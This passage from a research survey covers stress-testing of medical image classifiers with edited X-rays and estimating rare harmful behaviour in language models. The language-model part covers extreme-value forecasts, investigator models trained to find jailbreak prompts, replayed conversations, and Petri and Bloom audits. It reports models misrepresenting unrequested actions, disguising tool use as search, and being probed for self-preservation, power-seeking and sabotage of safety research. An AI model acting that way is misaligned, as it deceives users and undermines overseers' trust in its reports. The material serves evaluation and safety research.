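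A separate model, trained to match X-rays with reports, then scores each edit. It turns images and descriptions into vectors (lists of numbers), and the score is the cosine similarity between the change in the image's vector and the change in the description's. The researchers discarded edits that scored below 0.2.

### Three stress tests

The first test concerned COVID-19. All the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so a classifier could succeed by telling the collections apart. Pérez-García and colleagues edited out the signs of disease in the positive images and kept everything else, including the hospital's markers. The second test was the one with chest drains.

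Each test compared a classifier trained on the biased data with one trained on better data. For COVID-19, the better data had positive and negative cases from the same source. For pneumothorax, the better data came from a different collection, and the classifier trained on it also had to outline the pneumothorax and the drain.

| Test | Training data | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
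|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (2,774 edited images) | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| | Better | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax (628 edited images) | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| | Better | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The edited images are all free of the disease, so a classifier that always predicted "no disease" would score 100% on them. The score on edited images therefore means little without the score on real images.

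In the third test, the researchers added abnormalities to healthy X-rays, and two models had to outline the lungs. One had trained on 911 images of mostly healthy patients and the other on about 169,000 images of patients with various conditions. The scores measure overlap with the correct outline, where 100 is perfect.

| Added abnormality | Mostly healthy training data | Varied training data |
|---|---|---|
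| None | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation (a region of lung filled with fluid or tissue) | 85.9 | 88.1 |

The model trained on healthy patients lost more each time, but the gap is much smaller than in the other tests. This test also assumes that editing doesn't move the lungs at all. When the researchers used LANCE to add fluid, the model with varied training data scored only 80.1, because the edit had moved the edges of the lungs. Some of the loss in the table may have the same cause.

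### A dependence is not a rate of harm

If two images differ in only one feature and the classifier classifies them differently, its output depends on that feature. The test doesn't depend on how often such images occur, so it requires neither p(x) nor importance weights.

In the X-rays with drains, the classifier still classified the image as showing a pneumothorax after the researchers had removed it, so something else in the image was causing that classification. The drain is the obvious candidate, but this edit alone doesn't show that the drain is responsible. A more direct test would be to remove the drain as well and see whether the classification changes.

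The biased classifier was wrong on about 82% of the edited images, but estimating its rate of false alarms in practice also requires knowing how often such images occur. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a drain and no pneumothorax, the classifier would raise about 8 false alarms per 1,000 X-rays. On a ward that takes X-rays to decide when to remove drains, half the images might be of this kind, and it would raise about 410 per 1,000. The number of patients harmed would also depend on how often doctors acted on the false alarms.

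Real images can show how much a shortcut contributes to a classifier's errors. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a pneumothorax model with 40% of its false positives on images with drains, compared with the 16% expected if drains had no effect. After changes aimed at this problem, the share fell to 19%.

### Traces of the generator

The main threat to these tests is that the classifier may react to traces of the editing. RadEdit works on a compressed version of the X-ray, so even the area inside the keep mask is compressed and decompressed, which can alter fine detail. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell whether an edited image reflects the classifier's decision rule, what the generator has learned about normal images, or artefacts. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for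 Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found that artefacts in generated images affected the performance of diagnostic models, particularly on chest X-rays and ultrasound of the neck arteries.

Pérez-García and colleagues used the classifiers with better training data to check the edited images, reasoning that these classifiers should also have failed if the images were generally misleading. The COVID-19 result supports this argument well, since the better classifier did about equally well on real and edited images. The pneumothorax result is less clear because the better classifier lost 12 points. The researchers attribute the loss to some remaining bias, but traces or incomplete removal of the disease could also explain it. The filter offers limited protection because, by their own account, it is not suited to detecting the artefacts that LANCE and DiffEdit introduce.

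Incomplete removal deserves more attention, because a classifier is correct to report disease that remains in the image. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used RadEdit to add or remove fluid around the lungs. According to a separate classifier, the edit worked in only 57% of cases. An adapted version of the same model, which needs no masks, reached 68%.

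Pasting the original pixels back outside the edited area limits traces of editing there, but not inside it. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) do this everywhere outside the area their editor selects, which reduced the average change in protected regions from 0.0190 to 0.0075 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The most direct control is to put the original X-ray through the generator without requesting any change. If the classifier's output still changes, the requested edit can't be the cause. Xing and colleagues compared their edits with ordinary flips, small rotations and colour changes. These test whether the classifier is sensitive to disturbance in general, but they don't contain traces of the generator.

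Their main experiment addresses the problem differently. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs at ten levels of planted bias. The higher the level, the more strongly the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest predicted the disease. They then edited test images to look as though the beam had gone the other way. The edits changed 11% of answers at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest. The same generator made all the edits, so its traces alone probably don't explain the rise. A standard measure of accuracy on real images, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and gave little sign of the bias.

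In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built controls for a similar test on photographs of skin lesions. Their diffusion model has a setting for each of seven features that dermatologists look for. As positive controls, they trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known feature, using images matched on the other six. The test identified the right feature every time. An earlier pair of controls, built without matching, had failed because one had learned features that tend to accompany its target.

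They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which carried no information about melanoma. Yet 13% of the individual tests on these classifiers found a statistically significant rise in the melanoma score. A tester without this comparison could easily have reported those rises as real effects. On average, real melanoma classifiers responded to increased pigmentation about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones, which is much better evidence than statistical significance alone. But by a second model's measurements, the pigmentation edit increased a bluish-white haze, another of the seven features, more than it increased pigmentation.

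Another check is to train a detector to tell real images from edited ones. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) did this for edits that changed a patient's apparent race, and the detector performed little better than chance. This makes large, consistent editing traces unlikely, although a classifier could still respond to traces that the detector failed to learn.

### What expert readers notice

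Expert readers can catch faults that software misses. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) argues that computed quality scores for synthetic X-rays often disagree with experts' judgements. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist and a trainee examine 800 X-rays to which their editing tool had added a disease. The two readers judged 93% realistic, but the researchers acknowledged that this result might be optimistic because the readers saw no real images for comparison. For the journal version, Cooke and colleagues (2026) mixed edited X-rays with real ones, and readers judged 97% of the edited images realistic.

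The readers also found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other conditions, although nobody had requested it. Cooke and colleagues then tested four existing X-ray models and found that adding one disease changed their predictions for all the others, which they interpret as shortcut learning. Some of these changes may be correct, because if an edit adds a lung mass and also enlarges the heart, a model should detect both. This explains other results less well, such as changed hernia predictions after the editor added fluid to the lungs.

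Realistic images can still contain traces of how they were made, and Cooke and colleagues warn that changes readers can't see could distort the test. Even visible traces are easy to overlook in a single image. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists missed more of the synthetic X-rays when the generator had started from a real X-ray. They identified most of these missed images when they could compare them with a real X-ray. They recognized images with generated pneumothorax as synthetic more often than images with any other generated disease, probably because its fine lines are hard to reproduce.

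### Comparisons with real images

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, nine on X-rays from one make of scanner and nine on X-rays from another. They used a generative model to make each group's test images look as if the other make of scanner had taken them. They then compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real images from the other make, matched for age and pneumonia.

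The performance changes predicted using the edited images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes. Sharpening the images, the best of five ordinary distortions, gave a correlation of 0.30. The edited images also correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every combination of model and scanner.

However, performance fell for one group of nine classifiers and rose for the other, so predicting the direction of each group's change is enough to produce a high correlation, much as the one weak policy did in RoboArena. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings agree on which of a pair is higher, was only 0.49. A test that separated the two groups perfectly but ranked the classifiers at random within each would average 0.53, because 81 of the 153 pairs contain one classifier from each group. The experiment is good evidence that edited images can predict whether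 a change of scanner will reduce performance, but not that they can identify the most robust of nine similar classifiers.

When the researchers changed the patient's recorded sex instead, the correlation was 0.85, and for scanner changes in mammography it was 0.69. Tests on the edited mammograms underestimated the loss, particularly for one scanner. The generator had also trained on images from all the scanners involved, though without diagnoses. A hospital could therefore use the method before it has labelled images from a new scanner, but it would still need some unlabelled images from that scanner.

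Small differences between results on real and synthetic images matter more when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested the same classifiers on 16,761 real images and an equal number of synthetic ones with a matching mix of patients. Accuracy was 99.60% on the real images and 98.69% on the synthetic ones, a difference of less than one percentage point. But the error rates were 0.40% and 1.31%, so the synthetic images overstated the error rate more than threefold.

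Changing the apparent scanner is also a different task from removing a disease, so the agreement that Stammel and colleagues found doesn't validate RadEdit's result for chest drains. The 16 real images with a drain and no pneumothorax could provide a rough check. The biased classifier would get about 3 right if it did as badly on them as on the edited images, and about 15 if it matched its overall accuracy on real images. Pérez-García and colleagues don't report how many it got right, but they cite earlier work on real X-rays in which pneumothorax classifiers performed significantly worse on images with a drain and no pneumothorax.

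## Estimating how often a language model will do something rare

A language model usually gives varying responses to the same prompt, whereas an X-ray classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once.

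How often a model does something depends on which prompts people send and on how often each prompt produces the behaviour. If p(x) is the probability that a message in deployment is the prompt x, and r(x) is the chance that a response to x shows the behaviour, the overall probability is

P = Σ p(x) × r(x)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call r(x) the elicitation probability. Testers can measure it by running the model on the same prompt as often as they like. The deployment distribution, p(x), is much harder to estimate than it was for motorway traffic, because people write to a chatbot about anything, in any language, and some of them are trying to make it misbehave.

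### Very rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing a p(x) simple enough to write down. They studied three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its highest-scoring token, so r(x) was either 0 or 1. The rare behaviour was the output of one particular token.

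The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, so the English inputs contained common words in realistic proportions but rarely formed sentences.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, so plain sampling would rarely produce a given target token.

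Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. They draw inputs from a proposal of the form

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(s(x) / T)

where s(x) scores how strongly the input favours the target token and T controls the strength of the steering. This is the same distribution that guided diffusion aims for, with λ equal to 1/T. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) scores each input token separately, by how much it raises the target's score on average. It cannot represent combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input. It starts from a random input, repeatedly proposes replacing one token, and accepts or rejects each change so that it visits inputs in proportion to q(x).

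Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) does not, because it extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and record the activations just before the final output.
2. Split each record into a part a, along one chosen direction, and a part b, which contains everything else. The split makes a and b uncorrelated.
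3. Combine every a with every b, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records.
4. Calculate what share of these records would produce the target token.

Suppose the target token appears only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is that high on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the target's probability is one in 100 million. The 65,000 inputs contain on average about 6.6 high values of each part, almost certainly on different inputs. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 successes in 4.3 billion combinations. This matches the target's probability, even though the model never produced the target on those inputs.

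However, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If b were high on a tenth of the inputs where a is high, the true probability would be one in 100,000, and the estimate would be 1,000 times too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies assuming independence as a source of bias. Wu and Hilton's results also suggest bias, since QLD stopped improving with more samples while it was still less accurate than importance sampling.

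The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions. The loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. Here p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
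| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best single guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. But even MHIS reduced the loss by less than half compared with guessing a constant. The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens, which a tester facing an unknown risk would not have.

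Extrapolation remains of interest because a search for failing inputs can be hopeless. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. A developer could estimate the probability of a given code by treating the codes as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it. Training a model to lower an estimate from activations would also be a new way to make a behaviour rarer. Training it to lower an estimate from importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find failing inputs and train on them.

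The probability of failure on random tokens can be used to bound the probability of failure with real users, though not to predict it. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as under the tester's distribution, the failure probability in deployment is at most K times as high. With an estimate of one in a billion and a K of 1,000, the limit is one in a million. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might receive in deployment, partly to catch a model that behaves well only in training.

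This limit does not protect against someone who knows a failing input and sends it every time. If the tester drew 20 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 48,000, that exact input had a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so K would be about 10⁹⁴.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published in September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied rare-event estimation to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for responses that waste computing time by running far too long and, in open-weight models, also for endless repetition. Their method, RARETRAP, draws a point from a bell curve in a low-dimensional space and converts it into a prompt using a fixed rule based on a second language model's vocabulary.

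RARETRAP approaches the rare event in stages, much as DiFS did for the lunar lander. It keeps the runs with the most severe behaviour, generates variations on their prompts that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth three times and half of the final runs cross the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. Some estimates took as few as 200 runs of the tested model.

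The probabilities changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues used a different model to generate the prompts. They therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models on the same inputs, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Before each release, developers may test a model on 1,000 queries, but the released model will receive billions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied how to predict whether a model that shows no failures in such a test will fail after release.

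Queries that all produce refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, the tester can calculate a query's elicitation probability, r(x), exactly by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in that sentence. This works even if the model would produce the sentence only once in a trillion attempts, so the tester can identify which queries came closest to eliciting it even when none did.

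To extrapolate from these queries, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln r)

The score rises with r. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, describes the largest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which the chance of exceeding a high value s is

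P(ψ > s) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(s − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(s − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants. The approximation holds because 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small. Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting the right-hand side to 1/n gives

ψₙ = μ + β ln n

Converting back to the elicitation probability, rₙ, gives

−ln rₙ = exp(−μ) × n^(−β)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln rₙ by the same factor. The method estimates μ and β by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

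For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000. Since −ln r is proportional to the number of zeros in 1/r, it has fallen from 6 units to 4. Each further tenfold step, starting with the top 0.01%, multiplies it by two-thirds again.

| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ rₙ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query in n |
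|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the same rule holds for all queries and the model answers each one once, the chance of seeing the behaviour is about 0.13% in the 1,000-query test and about 74% over a million queries. More than 90% of this risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, and the test will contain about one of these. Averaging the elicitation probabilities in the test would therefore usually underestimate the risk.

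The forecast is sensitive to that one query. If its elicitation probability had been one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from one in 60 to about one in 160.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to comply with requests, to write 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four models would respond with a specific harmful sentence. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability in a large set. Their method used only the ten highest scores in the small set, while the comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

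The table converts the average errors, which Jones and colleagues measured on a logarithmic scale, into the factor by which a typical forecast missed.

| Queries in the test | Queries in the forecast | Increase | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times | 19 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 90 times | 16 | 325 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 times | 141 | 126 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 900 times | 22 | 586 |

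The size of the test seems to matter more than how far the forecast extrapolates, although the results for 90,000 queries are noisy because each subject's queries allowed only one such comparison. Overall, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 47, so the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 2,000. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and having fewer underestimates is useful in a safety test.

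The forecast chance of the harmful sentence appearing at least once was off by a factor of 14 for 10,000 queries and by a factor of 23 for 500,000 queries. The largest simulated deployments reused the original 100,000 queries, so they couldn't test whether the rule holds for queries rarer than one in 100,000.

Measuring the probability of a specific sentence misses responses that give the same dangerous information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. The elicitation probabilities were higher than for specific sentences, and forecasts of the highest one were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest.

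They also forecast how different instructions from developers would affect a model's willingness to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Across about 100,000 sets of instructions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it has to carry out a plan.

Sampling hundreds of responses to each query takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering the model's activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often. The tester then gives each response an importance weight to correct for this. With 500 samples, the method can estimate elicitation probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that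 probability, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses.

These weights correct for steering the responses, but someone still has to supply the prompts. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the test and deployment queries on each subject came from the same generator with the same instructions. The forecasts therefore depend on a larger number of future users behaving like past ones. In the example above, a million queries would produce the behaviour about 1.3 times on average. If one query in 1,000 used a new technique that elicits the behaviour 1% of the time, those queries alone would produce it an average of ten times.

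### Training a model to find the prompts

A developer can prepare for such users by searching for prompts that work. They could use reinforcement learning to train a second language model, called an investigator, to write these prompts. But if the best prompt so far succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, almost every attempt earns a reward of zero, as almost every simulated drive did in the Michigan work. Sarah Schwettmann of the non-profit research lab Transluce described this problem in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's solution, which is called the propensity bound.

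For each prompt x that the investigator writes, a separate proposal model q writes a response y. The proposal shows the behaviour much more readily than the model under test, p. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) sets out, the reward combines a judge's score, S, with a correction for how unlikely the response is under the model being tested:

reward = S(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x)

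The investigator can now improve before the tested model has ever shown the behaviour, because a prompt earns more if it makes a bad response less improbable. The average reward is also a lower bound:

E_q[S + ln p − ln q] ≤ ln E_p[exp(S)]

This bound follows from importance sampling and the fact that the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. If S is 0 for a response that shows the behaviour and minus infinity for any other, exp(S) is 1 or 0 respectively, so the right-hand side is ln r(x). With a graded judge, the bound also reflects how strongly the responses show the behaviour.

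The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the ideal proposal, as it was for guided diffusion. Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. If the proposal produces only bad responses, in the same proportions as the tested model does, the divergence is zero and the bound is also one in 10,000. If the divergence is 3, the bound is about one in 200,000. A low bound cannot show that a model is safe, because it may mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal is poor.

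The bound applies to a particular prompt, whether or not anyone would send it. The investigator could earn a high reward with a strange string of text, so testers have to require naturalness separately. Transluce says on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, that it trains investigators to write realistic prompts in ordinary language for models including Llama and Qwen. The judge can enforce such a requirement because it scores the prompt and response together, but Transluce's description doesn't compare the prompts with real users' messages.

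One possible test is to mix the investigator's prompts with real messages and see whether readers or a trained classifier can tell them apart. But a prompt could pass this test even if nobody ever sends it. Schwettmann also described early work on varying features of the prompts to see how each affects the response. This can show whether a behaviour depends on one odd detail or would appear across many ordinary conversations.

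In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue Transluce published in July 2026, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues used automated searches to find more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, including encouragement of self-harm. They grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produced the behaviour. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly every response.

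The automated judge was a weak point because searches tend to find prompts that exploit gaps in its instructions. An early version counted a harmless suggestion as encouragement of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label transcripts from the searches, and revised the judge's instructions until its judgments consistently matched the human labels.

A kind of prompt that produces harmful advice in 1% of responses may affect many users or none, depending on how often people write such prompts. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the frequencies it reports from its searches for failures. It designed those searches to find interesting cases and often tailored the details to particular models, so a lower rate in another model may only mean that nobody has found the version of the prompt that works on it.

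If users change, a given prompt is still as likely to elicit the behaviour, but more or fewer people may send it. By training against each new version of the model being tested, an investigator model can imitate users who adapt. Even if it finds no prompt that elicits the behaviour, a person with a different approach may still find one.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take the input distribution p(x) from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the unreleased model write the next response. Another model then checks the responses for misbehaviour. Because the conversations are sampled directly from something close to the deployment distribution, the results need no importance weights.

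OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates after release, and they applied the method to earlier releases retrospectively. Half of all predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. Jones and colleagues had much larger errors, but they were forecasting events too rare to appear in their tests.

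| Result | Predictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted the right direction of change | Prohibited content, several releases, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 |
| OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts predicted the right direction | Prohibited content, several releases, changes of at least 1.5 times | 7 of 13 |
| Simulation was closer than assuming no change | GPT-5.4, all categories | 11 of 20 |
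| Simulation was closer than assuming no change | GPT-5.4, changes of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 |

Over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average at predicting the rates than assuming that each would stay the same. Many rates barely changed, so that assumption was often nearly right. The simulation was more useful for the large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

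Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment with GPT-5.4 itself. The users' messages and the model were now correct, so any remaining error came from the simulation, such as web tools that behaved differently from the real ones. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' messages between releases would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

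That is reassuring about ordinary users, but the study compared successive versions of one product over a few months. OpenAI warns that a much more capable model or a new tool could change how people use it. The data also excludes conversations from business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People planning to misuse a model may be more common in those groups.

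Outside researchers can use the method with public conversations. Estimates based on the WildChat collection were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to be informative about common misbehaviour, even though the people in WildChat were using older models.

Replaying conversations cannot measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 5,000 times daily. Extreme-value forecasts could estimate the frequency of rarer behaviours, and Jones and colleagues suggest building the test sets for these forecasts from past usage or a small trial release.

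The paper also proposes applying the method to live traffic after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent messages, which would rise as users found better ways to provoke a behaviour. The forecast would then reflect current messages, and the developer might have time to respond before the first failure.

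## Simulated conversations for testing language models

Developers use simulations to test how a new model would behave over a long task that nobody has given it yet, such as managing a company's files and finding evidence of fraud in them. A second language model plays the user, the software and any other people involved. Replaying real conversations reveals little about this behaviour, because it shows only how the new model would answer messages that people have already sent, one reply at a time.

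In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has built its own tests on it. Version 3.0 came out in May 2026. At the same time, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

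### How Petri stages a conversation

Petri uses three language models. The target is the system under test, the auditor plays everyone and everything around it, and the judge scores the result. An audit runs as follows:

1. The tester writes a seed instruction, which describes the situation and the behaviour to look for in ordinary language.
2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts) and invents tools for it, such as an email account.
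3. The auditor sends a message as the user, and the target replies or uses a tool.
4. The tools don't exist, so the auditor writes whatever they would have returned, such as a list of emails.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the auditor ends the conversation or runs out of turns. If the target refuses or mentions being tested, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
6. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deceiving the user.

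The operator chooses the seed instructions, the three models, the number of turns and the qualities to score. Petri has more than 35 built-in qualities, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. Since version 3.0, operators can change the auditor and the target separately, and an add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that would surround it in real use. Meridian Labs has released updates up to at least version 3.0.9, one of which keeps the transcript when the judge refuses to score it. The missing scores could still bias an average if judges mostly refuse to score the most harmful transcripts.

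Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models from several developers on 181 seed instructions. Two auditors each ran every seed and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and rarely deceived users or cooperated with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, as it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

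Anthropic warns that these scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave. Suppose a library of 111 seeds contains 20 that tempt a model to lie, and the model lies in 10 of them, a rate of 9%. Adding 70 seeds on other subjects would lower the same model's rate to 5.5%.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

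*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) presents a companion tool for testers who already know which behaviour they want to measure. The tester describes the behaviour and may add example transcripts. One agent interprets the description, works out how the behaviour might appear, and writes scenarios designed to produce it. Another agent plays out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores the transcript. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

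Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging a user's delusions. They generated three suites of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. The current version, Petri Bloom, uses Petri's auditor and judge and includes more than 20 built-in behaviours. It also writes the scoring guide, and the operator can edit the generated scenarios before running them.

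A diversity setting controls how different the scenarios are. At 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each. A tester learns less from such a suite than from 50 unrelated scenarios, much as three Waymo cars entering the same closure were not three independent failures.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models with their labels. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes by these two models, which probably raised both correlations. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Its scores matched the human labels most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale, which is reassuring because the measure depends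 on a threshold.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared Petri judges with human labels on 65 transcripts. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all qualities at once.

A judge's errors matter much more when the behaviour is rare. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The judge flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but every flagged transcript the researchers checked was a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of innocent transcripts and the model sabotages one task in 1,000, about 20 of every 21 flags will be false, and the raw flag rate will mostly measure the judge's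 mistakes.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could distinguish models instructed to show ten odd behaviours from unmodified models, with the instructions hidden from the judge. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often as the instructed one.

### How staging changes the rate

An elicitation rate is a failure rate under q(x), the distribution of conversations that the generator produces, so it can change a lot with the choice of generator. One of the ten odd behaviours was growing peppier as a conversation went on. With most models playing the user, the altered model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 playing the user, the difference was about one point. The model that writes the scenarios matters too. When asked for political questions, GPT-5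 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model.

Conversation length can matter just as much, because Bloom's agent keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in each turn, it will appear in 23% of five-turn conversations and 64% of 20-turn ones.

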